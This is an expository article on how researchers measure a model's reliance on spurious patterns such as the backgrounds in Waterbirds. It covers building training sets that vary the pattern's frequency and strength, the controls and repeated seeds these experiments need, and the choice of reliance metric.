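# Testing robustness to spurious correlations by varying how often and how strongly misleading patterns appear in training data

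## Spurious patterns and the reason to vary them

A spurious correlation is an association in the training data between the label a model should predict and some part of the input that does not make that label correct. A model that relies on the association does well on data where it holds and fails where it doesn't. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a survey, mentions pneumonia classifiers that relied on metal tokens visible in chest X-rays, which differed between hospitals, and missed the signs of the disease. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes a large collection of sentence pairs in which words like "never" and "nobody" appear mostly when the second sentence contradicts the first. A model can score well on these pairs by spotting the negation word and ignoring what the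 sentences mean.

Researchers can study spurious patterns by planting one in a training set, so that they know exactly what is there. They then train a model and test it on examples where the pattern no longer helps. They learn more by repeating this many times, varying how common and how conspicuous the pattern is, and tracking how much the model comes to depend on it.

### Birds on the wrong background

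The standard example is Waterbirds, an image set from the same 2019 paper. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of a collection of bird photographs and pasted them onto scenes from another collection. Seabirds and waterfowl (albatrosses, gulls, pelicans, mallards and so on) got the label "waterbird", and every other species got "landbird". The water scenes show oceans or natural lakes, the land scenes bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set 95% of the waterbirds sit on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The remaining 5% of each sit on the wrong background. *ExMap* (2024) lists the resulting counts, 4,795 images in all:

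| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| **Landbird** | 3,498 (aligned) | 184 (conflicting) |
| **Waterbird** | 56 (conflicting) | 1,057 (aligned) |

The bird is the *core feature*, the part of the input that determines the correct label. The background is the *spurious pattern*, which correlates with the label in training but does not determine it. The spurious pattern points to the correct label in an *aligned* example and to a wrong one in a *conflicting* example, or counterexample. Much of the literature, including *Just Train Twice* (2021), calls the aligned cells majority groups and the conflicting cells minority groups.

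A *confounder* is a common cause of two things that makes them correlated even though neither causes the other. In the X-ray case, the hospital could be a confounder. It determines which token appears in the picture, and if one hospital takes in sicker patients than another, it also bears on how likely the patient is to have pneumonia. In Waterbirds, the researchers created the correlation directly by choosing the background to match the label 95 times in 100. The dataset is useful because they know where the correlation comes from and can change it at will.

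*Reliance* is how much a trained model's output changes when only the spurious pattern changes. One way to measure it is to paste a gull from a lake scene into a bamboo forest and compare the model's predictions for the two images. This swap is an *intervention*, meaning that someone sets the background regardless of what would usually determine it. Most published work reports a less direct measure, the model's accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background. To make that figure less noisy, Sagawa and colleagues split each type of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds in the test images.

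### Why ordinary training uses the background

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, looks for the model f with the smallest average error over the n training examples:

L(f) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets worse. Nothing in this sum depends on which part of the image a prediction came from, so using any feature that predicts the label will lower the sum.

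A rule that uses only the background, labeling water images "waterbird" and land images "landbird", correctly classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. Labeling every image "landbird" would get 77% right, because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. A model could misclassify every waterbird on a land background and lose only 1.2 percentage points of training accuracy.

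The order in which networks learn features makes this worse. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) points out that networks learn low-variation features early in training, and that the background in Waterbirds is one of these. Once the model can classify most images correctly from the background alone, those images contribute little further error, so training does little to make the model use the bird.

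A large network can memorise the 240 conflicting images. In the 2019 experiments the ordinary model classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On new images it reached 97.3% on average but only 60.0% on its worst group. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, explain that a network with more capacity than it needs to fit its training data can reach zero training error using either the background or the bird. If it uses the background, it has to memorise only the conflicting images, whereas using the bird requires memorising every image in which the bird is hard to make out, and there may be far more of those. Training tends to settle on the solution with less to memorise, which they prove for a simplified linear model. The network therefore tends to rely on the background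 when conflicting images are rare and the background is clearer than the bird. An experimenter can vary these two conditions separately.

### One correlation, one point

The standard version of Waterbirds has a fixed share of conflicting images, 5%. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) lists a share of 0.5% for BFFHQ, a set of face images in which age correlates with gender, and zero for ImageNet-9, in which objects correlate with their backgrounds. Comparing these benchmarks does not isolate the effect of the share, because the images, the task and the pattern also differ.

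A *sweep* is a series of training runs that differ in one chosen quantity, such as how often a misleading pattern appears, while everything else stays fixed. Plotting a model's reliance on the pattern against that quantity gives a *reliance curve*. A benchmark with one fixed correlation supplies only one point on such a curve, and two models can rely on the pattern equally at that point but differ everywhere else.

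In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested the same methods on training sets in which 95% or 100% of the images followed the misleading pattern. In one task, the model has to tell men from women, with the women mostly in kitchens and the men on construction sites. Two of the methods began with extra training on cut-out figures over random backgrounds. One used ordinary labels, and the other trained the network to represent each figure the same way whatever the background. With the image encoder SigLIP 2, the two methods performed almost equally at 95%, with worst-group accuracies of 76.2% and 75.8%. At 100%, the first method's accuracy fell to 63.5%, while the second's barely changed, at 75.3%.

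Rankings can also reverse. On Waterbirds with a CLIP encoder, ordinary fine-tuning beat the correction method PruSC by 72.6% to 56.4% at the 95% setting but lost to it by 23.8% to 36.9% at 100%. The 2020 simulations by Sagawa and colleagues show a similar reversal for model size. When 90% of the examples were aligned and the spurious feature was much clearer than the genuine one, a small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while the largest models levelled off around 55%. When aligned and conflicting examples were equal in number, large models did better than every small one. Someone who tested only one of these settings would draw a conclusion about model size that is wrong for the other.

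In the 100% setting, called *perfectly confounded data*, there are no conflicting examples, and the core feature and the spurious pattern predict the label equally well. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) uses a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appears on its matching background, and runs the task twice, once with the bird as the right answer and once with the background. Each training image has the same label in both tasks, so they differ only at test time. If a model learns to rely on the bird rather than the background, something other than the labels must have led it to do so.

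### Rarity, clarity or the model

Suppose a model correctly classifies 60% of waterbirds in forests. The 56 training examples may have been too few, a forest may be easier to recognise than a small bird in front of it, or the model may already have tended to use backgrounds before training on this task. These problems would need different remedies, but we can't tell from the score alone which one we have.

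Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) separate the influences similarly in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*. They argue that a benchmark's behaviour depends on how often the label and the pattern occur together, how easily the model can predict the pattern, and how easily it can predict the label. The usual statistical measures of correlation capture only the co-occurrence, so they built a measure, K, from two copies of a network, one trained normally and one trained with extra weight on the rare groups. K is the logarithm of how many times more probable the correct labels in the worst group are under the second copy than under the first. A high K means that the spurious correlation is what makes the task hard.

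They then made two new image sets with the same number of images per group as Waterbirds. Citybirds puts the birds in front of urban or rural scenes. Animals vs. Plants uses the continent where the photograph was taken, Asia or Europe, in place of the background. Waterbirds and Citybirds both have a K of 1.32, while Animals vs. Plants has a K of 0.22. Frequency cannot explain this difference because the group sizes are identical. The continent is hard to detect in the images, and a simple classifier on top of a pretrained network predicted it no better than chance. Adding visual noise to Waterbirds also changed K without changing the label–background correlation. Noise on the backgrounds lowered K, and noise on the birds raised it.

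Even within Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy depends on more than how often each group appears. *Mind the Tail* (2026) reports training on small subsets with fixed quotas for the four groups. Filling the quotas with difficult images gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.2%, and filling them with easy ones gave 64.0%.

Most models tested on Waterbirds were first trained on many other images. Zaazou and Thomas also tested CLIP without any Waterbirds training, and it scored 74.5% on average and 51.3% on its worst group. *SpurLens* (2025) likewise found that the performance of multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures, varied with the background when they were tested without training on the dataset. These results call for some caution because, as *SpurLens* notes, pasted-together images look odd, and that alone may cause mistakes. *MaskTune* (2022) also found landbirds mislabeled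 as waterbirds because their species names were similar, and released a corrected dataset.

For these reasons, the well-known Waterbirds scores are mostly of historical interest. The 60.0% from 2019 describes one network trained with one recipe. Even on the perfectly confounded version, *Invariance Pair Guidance* reached 86.3%, compared with 56.7% for the best earlier result among its comparisons. By 2026, Zaazou and Thomas had passed 90% on that version through extra training on birds over random backgrounds, which provides evidence that the confounded set lacks.

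### Spawrious

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) designed *Spawrious* to give tighter control over the correlation. The benchmark has four dog breeds and six backgrounds, such as beach, jungle and snow. A text-to-image model generated the pictures, and a captioning model filtered out those without a recognisable dog, leaving about 152,000. Every breed has the same number of images, so the benchmark avoids the class imbalance in Waterbirds.

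In the one-to-one versions, each breed has its own background, which appears in 97% of its images in one part of the training data and 87% in another. The remaining images show the breed on a background that all four breeds share. At test time, the breeds appear on different backgrounds, mostly ones paired with other breeds in training. In the many-to-many versions, each of two pairs of breeds appears only on its own pair of backgrounds during training, and the two pairs swap backgrounds at test time.

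Both kinds come in easy, medium and hard versions. The correlation percentages are the same at all three levels, and only the pairing of breeds with backgrounds changes. Lynch and colleagues sorted the pairings by how badly an ordinary classifier did on them, and say they have no theory of why some are harder. The order of difficulty may depend on the network as well as the images. On the many-to-many sets, an ordinary 18-layer network scored 72.5%, 51.4% and 47.0% from easy to hard, whereas a 50-layer network scored 83.8%, 53.1% and 58.7%, doing better on hard than on medium. However, the runs varied enough that the 50-layer network's gap between medium and hard is weak evidence.

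Spawrious keeps the frequency of the spurious pattern fixed while some aspect of its clarity changes, and nobody has measured by how much. A sweep has to change one factor by known amounts. This is easy with Waterbirds because Sagawa and colleagues published the scripts that generate the images, with settings for the relative sizes of the groups.

Experiments can vary how often the misleading pattern appears and how strongly. Frequency can mean the pattern's *prevalence*, the share of training examples that contain it, or its *agreement rate*, the share of those in which it points to the correct label. Strength here means *relative strength*, or how large, clear or easy to learn the pattern is compared with the core feature. Plotting a model's reliance on the pattern against either frequency or strength mostly takes computing time, but the curve is harder to interpret. Suppose a bird classifier's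 reliance on the background stays near zero until the background matches the label in 99% of examples, then rises sharply. The model may have learned what a waterbird looks like from a handful of counterexamples, or the background may have been too faint to be worth using until then. Even if the model did learn from the counterexamples, that may or may not amount to causal reasoning.

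## Constructing training sets that differ only in how often the pattern appears

Training sets that differ only in how often a pattern appears are hard to build, partly because "how often" can mean four different things, and changing one usually changes another.

### Four quantities called frequency

Suppose a training set has n examples. Of these, A are aligned, C are conflicting, and the rest don't carry the pattern.

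| Quantity | Formula | Value in Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | (A + C) / n | 100% |
| Agreement rate | A / (A + C) | 95% |
| Number of pattern-carrying examples | A + C | 4,795 |
| Number of conflicting examples | C | 240 |

The prevalence in Waterbirds is 100% because every image has either a land or a water background.

Papers use different names for prevalence and agreement rate. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, call prevalence the "spurious frequency". *Exploring the Impact of Dataset Bias on Dataset Distillation* (2024) uses "biased rate" for the agreement rate. Wang and Wang (2024), in *On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation*, call the agreement rate a correlation ratio and compute it for each class before averaging. The average can obscure large differences between classes. If the pattern agrees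 with the label in 100% of one class and 80% of the other, the average is 90%, but every conflicting example belongs to the second class.

We can compare prevalence and agreement rate by working out how many bits of information the pattern carries about the label. With two equally common labels, someone who knows nothing about an example has 1 bit of uncertainty about its label. If the chance of one label is q, the uncertainty is

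H(q) = −q · log₂ q − (1 − q) · log₂(1 − q)

Suppose a yellow square appears on 2% of the images, always in the same class. The square removes all uncertainty about the class of those images. The other 98% of the images split 48 to 50 between the classes, which leaves 0.9997 bits of uncertainty. The square therefore carries 1 − 0.98 × 0.9997, or about 0.02 bits, of information about the class.

Now suppose every image has one of two backgrounds, and the background matches the label 95% of the time. The remaining uncertainty about the label is H(0.95), or 0.29 bits, so the background provides about 0.71 bits, 35 times as much as the square, even though the square has the higher agreement rate. A model would get 52% of the labels right using only the square and 95% using only the background.

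Two patterns can also carry the same information about the label but produce very different training sets. If a pattern has two versions, one for each label, and its prevalence p and agreement rate a are the same in both classes, it carries p · (1 − H(a)) bits. A pattern that appears in half the examples and always agrees with the label carries 0.5 bits, as does one that appears in every example and agrees 89% of the time. In a training set of 10,000 examples, the first pattern has no conflicting examples and the second has 1,100.

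When labels are balanced, a pattern with only one version, like the yellow square, can't appear on more than half the examples without also appearing in the other class, which lowers its agreement rate. If it appears on every example, it doesn't help the model predict the label. Raising prevalence to 100% while keeping the agreement rate high therefore requires a pattern with a version for each label.

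### Counts and percentages

When 1% of the examples conflict with the pattern, a training set of 1,000 has 10 conflicting examples and a training set of 100,000 has 1,000. A model might memorise 10 exceptions, but 1,000 may be enough to teach it the core feature. The percentage may also matter more than the count, because ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. To test which matters more, a sweep has to change one and hold the other fixed.

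| Training set | Examples | Prevalence | Agreement rate | Pattern-carrying | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 | 100% | 99% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Large, same percentages | 100,000 | 100% | 99% | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Large, same number of conflicting examples | 100,000 | 100% | 99.99% | 100,000 | 10 |
| Large, rarer pattern | 100,000 | 1% | 99% | 1,000 | 10 |

Many published sweeps vary only the percentage of conflicting images. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), for instance, reports results on coloured handwritten digits as this percentage falls from 20% to 1%. It describes this as a stronger spurious correlation, although only the percentage changes. Percentages are also misleading when compared across datasets. In *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022), the "1%" setting means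 491 conflicting images of coloured digits, 192 of faces, and 14 in BAR, a set of photographs of people performing actions.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, treat the number of occurrences and the agreement rate as separate axes. They count how many times a word appears in a dataset, m, and the share of those appearances that go with a particular label, r. If the word had nothing to do with the label, that share should be close to some baseline r₀, such as one half for two balanced labels. Their test statistic is

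z = (r − r₀) / √(r₀ · (1 − r₀) / m)

With a baseline of one half, a word that appears once has a z of only 1, even though it agrees with its label 100% of the time. A word that agrees 60% of the time has a z of 2 if it appears 100 times and 20 if it appears 10,000 times. Earlier researchers ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which in a balanced dataset depends only on the agreement rate and so puts words that appear once at the top. z measures how sure we can be that a correlation isn't due to chance, but a high z doesn't guarantee that a model will rely on the word.

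A formula from Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, makes the case for separate sweeps more precise. They model a network's error on a group of examples as

error ≈ σ² / n_g^u + τ² / n^v + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from that group, n is the size of the whole training set, and the experimenter estimates the other symbols from the results. Suppose the group is the conflicting examples. If the training set grows while their percentage stays at 1%, the first two terms shrink together, so we can't tell which one lowered the error. Adding conflicting examples while keeping n fixed changes only the first term, and increasing n while keeping n_g fixed changes only the second. The formula doesn't always fit. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports that performance on some groups, such as those defined by gender in the medical dataset MIMIC,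 didn't improve at all when those groups made up a larger share of the training data.

A grid that combines each percentage with each dataset size covers both kinds of sweep. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) includes one for coloured digits, with up to 99% of each digit in its majority colour and between 100 and 50,000 training images. At 95%, a random set of 100 images has about 5 in other colours, and a random set of 50,000 has about 2,500. A network makes more updates in each pass through a larger dataset, so an experimenter who fixes the number of passes also changes the length of training when changing the dataset size.

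### Choosing and inserting the pattern

Yang and colleagues took three standard image sets (handwritten digits, clothing, and small photographs of objects and animals), each with 50,000 or 60,000 training images. They picked a target class, such as the digit zero, and a pattern, such as a small square in the top-left corner. They then replaced randomly chosen images from that class with copies that had the pattern added. For the digits and the clothing, they varied the number of altered images from 0 to 5,000.

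In this design, the agreement rate is always 100%, and prevalence ranges from 0 to about 8%. Because the dataset size is fixed, prevalence and the number of examples with the pattern rise together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The pattern should be absent from the original data. Otherwise its true prevalence is higher than the experimenter thinks, and the existing copies may appear with a different label. It also shouldn't cover the core feature, since a square pasted over a bird's head makes the bird harder to recognise as well as adding a shortcut. The pattern shouldn't resemble another class either. One of the seven patterns that Yang and colleagues tried was designed to look like the digit one, and a network might respond to it because of that resemblance, whatever label it was paired with in training. The pattern has to stay the same throughout the sweep, because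 making it bigger or brighter would change its relative strength too.

Experimenters can put the pattern into the data by *replacement* or *addition*. Suppose they have 1,000 waterbirds and 1,000 landbirds and want 100 waterbirds with a yellow square. With replacement, they paint the square onto 100 of the existing waterbirds. This keeps the total and the class balance the same, but leaves only 900 waterbirds without a square. With addition, they add 100 new waterbirds that have the square. This keeps all the original images, but it enlarges the dataset and raises the share of waterbirds to 52.4%. If the model then predicts "waterbird" more often, this may be because waterbirds are more common, and any improvement in recognising them may come from the 100 extra examples.

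Replacement is usually better for a sweep because these side effects of addition grow with the number of examples added. Painting the pattern onto an existing image is also better than swapping in a different image, because swapping changes the bird as well as the square. But some patterns are hard to paint on. For one experiment, Yang and colleagues used photographs of objects in natural contexts such as autumn scenes. They removed every training image with a given context, then added a few from a single class, such as airplanes in autumn. The change in class balance hardly matters with ten added images, which are less than 0.02% of the training set, but it would matter with thousands.

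A single paper sometimes uses both methods under the same percentages. In *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, the coloured digits always total 55,000, so each extra conflicting image replaces an aligned one. BAR instead has 1,761 aligned images in both of its settings, and the number of conflicting images rises from 14 to 85. The two sweeps are therefore different experiments, although BAR grows by only 4%, so its size probably explains little of any improvement.

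### Holding the rest fixed

Training sets that differ in how often a pattern appears should at least have the same size and class balance. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) also controlled sentence structure. They trained small language models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both of two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main auxiliary, which is the correct rule in English. The training data also included statements for the model to copy, and the experiment varied how many of these had a clause embedded in the middle. In one sweep, every training set had 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements. To make new statements, they reused the grammatical structures of existing ones with newly drawn words, so that the variety of structures stayed the same as the mix changed.

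*What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) uses even more closely matched text to test a score that measures how strongly a model's answers depend on the period its training text comes from. The researchers created text for eight invented eras, with the same number of words, names and answers in each, and varied only how the evidence for each answer was spread across the eras. The score rose from 0.229 to 0.351 when the evidence depended on the era, but a steady 50/50 mix of conflicting evidence didn't raise it. Because the totals were equal, the amount of text can't explain the result.

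The experimenter must also choose which examples get the pattern. If they take the first 100 waterbirds in a folder, the photographs may all come from one photographer or show one species. If they choose clear photographs, the model may learn those easily without the pattern. Random choice prevents systematic links between the pattern and other properties, but it can't prevent coincidences when the numbers are small. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) calculates that if an irrelevant property is present in half of all images, the chance that n randomly chosen images all have it or all lack it is 2^(1−n). For five images that is 1 in 16. Among a hundred such unrelated properties, about six would be present in all five images or absent from all five by chance, and the model could learn any of them instead of the planted pattern. The experimenter therefore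 needs to repeat the random choice as well as the training.

### Repeating the runs

Training runs on identical data still differ in their random starting weights and the order of the examples, both of which are fixed by a number called the *seed*. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the language model BERT 100 times on the same sentence pairs. Accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8% on the standard test, but from 0% to 66.2% on pairs with subject and object swapped, where the model has to recognise that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports a similar contrast for speech recognition. Across six seeds, word error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on recordings like the training data and by 8.57 points on recordings from another collection.

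A researcher who does only one run at each frequency could easily mistake differences between runs for an effect of frequency. Averaging over several runs helps, but the average can also mislead. With some mixtures of statements, Qin and colleagues found that the runs that stabilized had learned either the correct rule or the wrong one. These runs scored about 100% or about 0% on the sentences that distinguish the two rules, so an average of 50% would not describe any of them. Qin and colleagues used 50 seeds, which was enough to see the split, but with the five seeds that many studies use, every run could learn the same rule.

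Fixing the seed may not be enough to make a run repeatable. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) restarted a language model's training from the same saved state, with the same documents in the same order, and still got different results. They attribute this to noise from spreading the computation across many chips.

### Controls

The first control is a training set with no planted pattern. Yang and colleagues found that adding a pattern to test images lowered accuracy even for networks trained without it, especially when the pattern was large. Without this control, we would attribute the whole drop to learned reliance on the pattern, when some of it comes from damaging the images.

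The second control, the random-label control, has the pattern on the same number of training examples but with no connection to the label. It shows how a model behaves after training on the pattern when the pattern doesn't help predict the label. The experimenter builds it by drawing the pattern-carrying examples from both classes. Scrambling the labels of those examples would also break the link, but it would make some labels wrong, and the core feature would become less predictive. With very few examples, the experimenter should split them evenly between the classes rather than randomly, because four random examples have a 1 in 8 chance of all coming from the same class.

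*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) uses further controls to test whether a model learns to avoid a phrasing because the usual alternative keeps appearing in its training data. The experiment tripled the frequency of the usual form for ten verbs and gave ten other verbs balanced data. Another condition boosted the unusual form instead. If only frequency mattered, the two boosts should have had equal and opposite effects. Boosting the usual form moved the measure by 0.73 and boosting the unusual form moved it by −0.29, so raw frequency alone can't explain the result.

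Nadkarni and colleagues tested whether a model learns facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, from documents that mention both terms. They replaced such documents in a stretch of training data with unrelated ones and left the other documents in their original order. This affected 0.5% to 4.7% of the data and lowered accuracy on the targeted facts, though it stayed at least 30 points above a simple baseline. Replacing every document that mentioned either term stopped the learning completely, but affected 17.3% to 43.7% of the data. A change that large might have harmed the model in general, so they also checked facts they hadn't targeted and found that accuracy on those barely changed.

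### Finding N occurrences and making them

Comparing models trained on existing datasets in which the pattern happens to be rare or common can give misleading results, although it is easier than constructing new datasets. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) shows this by comparing corpora that happen to contain something N times with corpora constructed to contain it exactly N times. The paper studies how much data a model needs to learn a task, rather than spurious patterns, but the same problem applies to both.

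Their data are strings generated by probabilistic finite automata. At each of its states, an automaton either stops or emits a symbol and moves to another state, with fixed probabilities. The emitted symbols form the string.

One of their automata has two branches. The first produces strings containing only a's. The second, the parity branch, produces strings that start with b and contain an odd number of b's, with any number of a's among them. To predict where such a string can end, a model has to track whether it has seen an odd or even number of b's. Earlier theoretical work suggests that this is hard and that strings of a's are easy for transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

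A single probability determines how often the automaton takes each branch. Changing it changes the number of parity strings, but also the typical string length, because the two branches produce strings of different lengths. If a model trained on few parity strings does badly on them, the cause may be the shortage of examples, the change in lengths, or the difficulty of parity for that kind of network.

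Snæbjarnarson and colleagues define two quantities using M, the trained model's error on the target; D, the corpus; and P, the set of corpora that contain the target exactly N times.

μ_obs = E[M | D ∈ P]

μ_int = E[M | do(D ∈ P)]

The first is the expected error among corpora that happen to fall in P. The "do" in the second marks an intervention, so it is the expected error when the experimenter forces the corpus into P. Both are averages over automata, but with different weights. If e(A) is the expected error after training on a corpus from automaton A with exactly N occurrences, then for a finite collection of automata

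μ_obs = Σ P(A | D ∈ P) · e(A)

μ_int = Σ P(A) · e(A)

Suppose two automata are equally common, an easy one with an error of 0.1 and a hard one with an error of 0.5. The easy one produces exactly N occurrences 9% of the time, and the hard one does so 1% of the time. Among corpora that happen to have N occurrences, nine in ten come from the easy automaton, so the observed average error is 0.14. Forcing both automata to produce N occurrences gives an average error of 0.30. The automaton is a confounder because it affects both the number of occurrences and the difficulty of the task.

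Generating corpora until one has exactly N occurrences of the target takes exponentially longer the further N is from the automaton's usual number. The researchers instead replace each probability in the automaton with a list of the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and more occurrences. When two steps are combined, so are their lists. For example, if each step has a 0.3 chance of producing the target, the list for each is (0.7, 0.3), and the list for both together is (0.49, 0.42, 0.09). The researchers call this algebra of lists the binning semiring. They can use it to choose how many occurrences each string should have, so that the total is N, and then generate each string one symbol at a time, adjusting the probabilities to the number of occurrences still needed.

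They measured error only at the state or symbol they had targeted, because an average over the whole automaton could hide a failure there. On the parity automaton, the observed and forced curves differed for both transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network. As parity examples increased, the transformer's error at one of the parity states levelled off, while the LSTM's fell to about a tenth of the transformer's.

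The clearest failure came from 952 random automata with 50 states and 10 symbols. When the researchers forced the number of times a symbol occurred, on 97 of these automata, error fell as the count rose. In the unforced corpora, error rose with the count until about 250 occurrences, then fell. The initial rise occurred because automata that naturally produce a symbol only a few times tend to be easier to learn, not because extra examples made the symbol harder to learn.

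They then fixed the layout of a single 40-state automaton and varied only its probabilities. The two curves still differed at most of the states they examined, in some cases by about a factor of ten at low counts. At one state, however, the curves were nearly parallel. Researchers therefore can't apply one correction for confounding everywhere.

These experiments used small networks of a single size, and Snæbjarnarson and colleagues don't present them as a thorough comparison of architectures. Their intervention also has the usual problem with replacement, because each corpus has a fixed number of strings and one with more parity strings must have fewer strings of a's. But they kept the correct answers the same by training each network on the automaton's exact probabilities for the next symbol instead of on the symbol that actually followed. Forcing the count then changes how much training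 a network gets at the target without changing what it should predict there. Ordinary datasets don't provide exact probabilities, and counting a feature of natural text would usually require approximate labels. The counts for a planted pattern are exact if the pattern was originally absent from the data.

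## Measuring how far a model relies on the pattern

Researchers usually measure reliance by counting a model's mistakes on examples that conflict with the pattern, but this count doesn't show whether the model followed the pattern or is just weak at the task.

Suppose three models each classify 100 birds twice, once on the matching background and once on the other one.

| Model | Right on both | Right only on matching background | Right only on other background | Wrong on both | Accuracy, aligned | Accuracy, conflicting |
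|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak** | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| **Reliant** | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 60% |
| **Erratic** | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60% | 60% |

All three models get 60% of the conflicting images right. But swapping the background never changes the weak model's answers, while it changes each of the other two models' answers for 40 birds. All of the reliant model's changes match the pattern in the training data. Half of the erratic model's changes go against it, so the two halves cancel out in its accuracies.

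### Accuracy on conflicting examples

The share of conflicting test examples that a model gets right is the most direct score. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, calls it bias-conflicting accuracy. For the more common worst-group accuracy, if A_g is the accuracy on group g,

worst-group accuracy = min A_g over all groups g

A model that scores 99%, 84%, 62% and 95% on the four Waterbirds groups has a worst-group accuracy of 62%.

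A model can do badly on its worst group for reasons unrelated to the spurious pattern. Bell and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 37.8% for the best method on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in different contexts, compared with 87.0% for the best method on Waterbirds. Yet their measure K is −0.47 for NICO++, which means that giving the rare groups more weight in training made the correct labels in the worst group less probable. The task is hard, but apparently not because of the spurious correlation. The best method on Waterbirds was also the second worst on NICO++, so a ranking by worst-group accuracy may not carry over to another dataset.

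Another option is to change the agreement rate of the test set. If a is that rate, accuracy is

A(a) = a · A_aligned + (1 − a) · A_conflicting

The model that relies on the pattern scores 98% when a is 95%, 80% when a is 50%, and 62% when the correlation is inverted so that a is 5%. When a is zero, the pattern conflicts with the correct label in every test example.

With two labels, accuracy well below 50% on a test where the pattern always points to the wrong label is strong evidence that a model relies on the pattern. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five integers is odd or even. The shortcut was to use whether the largest integer is odd or even. One-layer models trained on data where the shortcut gave the right answer 70% or 90% of the time averaged 90% to 100% accuracy on examples where it was right, but only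 1% to 20% where it was wrong. Guessing would have scored 50%, so these models were following the shortcut.

Some researchers report the gap in performance between a test set that keeps the training correlation and one that randomises it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a shortcut (a coloured square, a matching background or a colour cast) that agreed with the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of examples. In the randomised test, the shortcut agreed with the label 10% of the time, which is chance for ten classes.

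This gap is awkward to use in a sweep because it changes with a even if the model stays the same. By the formula above, it equals (a − 0.1) · (A_aligned − A_conflicting). For a model with accuracies of 95% and 75%, it is 8 points when a is 50% and 17 points when a is 95%. Dembinsky and colleagues' models did change, as shown by their accuracy on the randomised test, which fell as the training correlation rose. A reliance curve should therefore use the same test set at every point.

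### Adding the pattern to test images

When the pattern is a small square, the experimenter can add it to ordinary test images and record

accuracy drop = A_clean − A_pattern-added

Yang and colleagues add the pattern only to images from outside the target class, where following it produces an error. Suppose this lowers accuracy from 98% to 90% for a network trained with the square, and from 98% to 95% for a control network trained without it. Then only 5 of the 8 points lost are evidence of learned reliance.

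Accuracy registers a change only when the predicted label changes. Yang and colleagues therefore also define a *spurious score*, which uses probabilities. Let f(x) be the probability that the network gives the target class for image x, and let x⁺ be the same image with the pattern added. The score is the share of test images for which

f(x⁺) − f(x) > ε

They set the threshold ε to one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.1 for the ten digits. If the square raises the probability of "zero" by more than 0.1 on 300 of 1,000 test images, the spurious score is 30%.

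They count threshold crossings rather than taking an average because they don't know in advance how a network's probabilities will respond. An average might rise and fall, or scale in some other way that is hard to explain. The threshold keeps tiny numerical errors out of the count. They report similar conclusions with other thresholds.

Counting images and averaging changes in probability can give quite different results. If one network's probability of "zero" rises by 0.08 on every image, and another's rises by 0.8 on a tenth of the images and doesn't change on the rest, both average 0.08, but their spurious scores are 0% and 10%. If the probability rises by 0.5 on half the images and falls by 0.5 on the other half, the average change is zero but the spurious score is 50%.

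The count also loses information, since a rise of 0.11 counts as much as one of 0.99. In Yang and colleagues' theoretical model, a linear classifier's score is always 0 or 1, so they analyse the difference in predictions instead. I would report the average and the count together, preferably with a histogram of the individual changes.

### Editing only the pattern

For Waterbirds, this means swapping the background. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, do this and measure

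Δ(x) = z_c(x) − z_c(x′)

Here x′ is the edited image, c is the class predicted for the original, and z_c is the model's raw score for that class before conversion to a probability. Suppose the scores for waterbird and landbird are 3.0 and 0.5 when the bird is on a lake, and 1.2 and 0.5 when the background is edited to a forest. Then Δ is 1.8, and the probability of "waterbird" falls from 92% to 67%. The predicted label stays the same, so this change would not affect accuracy.

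A raw score can also change without affecting the prediction. If both scores fell by 1.8, Δ would again be 1.8, but the probabilities would stay the same. Comparing the difference between the two scores avoids this problem. Wang and Lu also keep only image pairs whose Δ exceeds a threshold. This suits their study of how a cue's influence spreads through a network, but an average over those pairs would overstate reliance across the whole test set.

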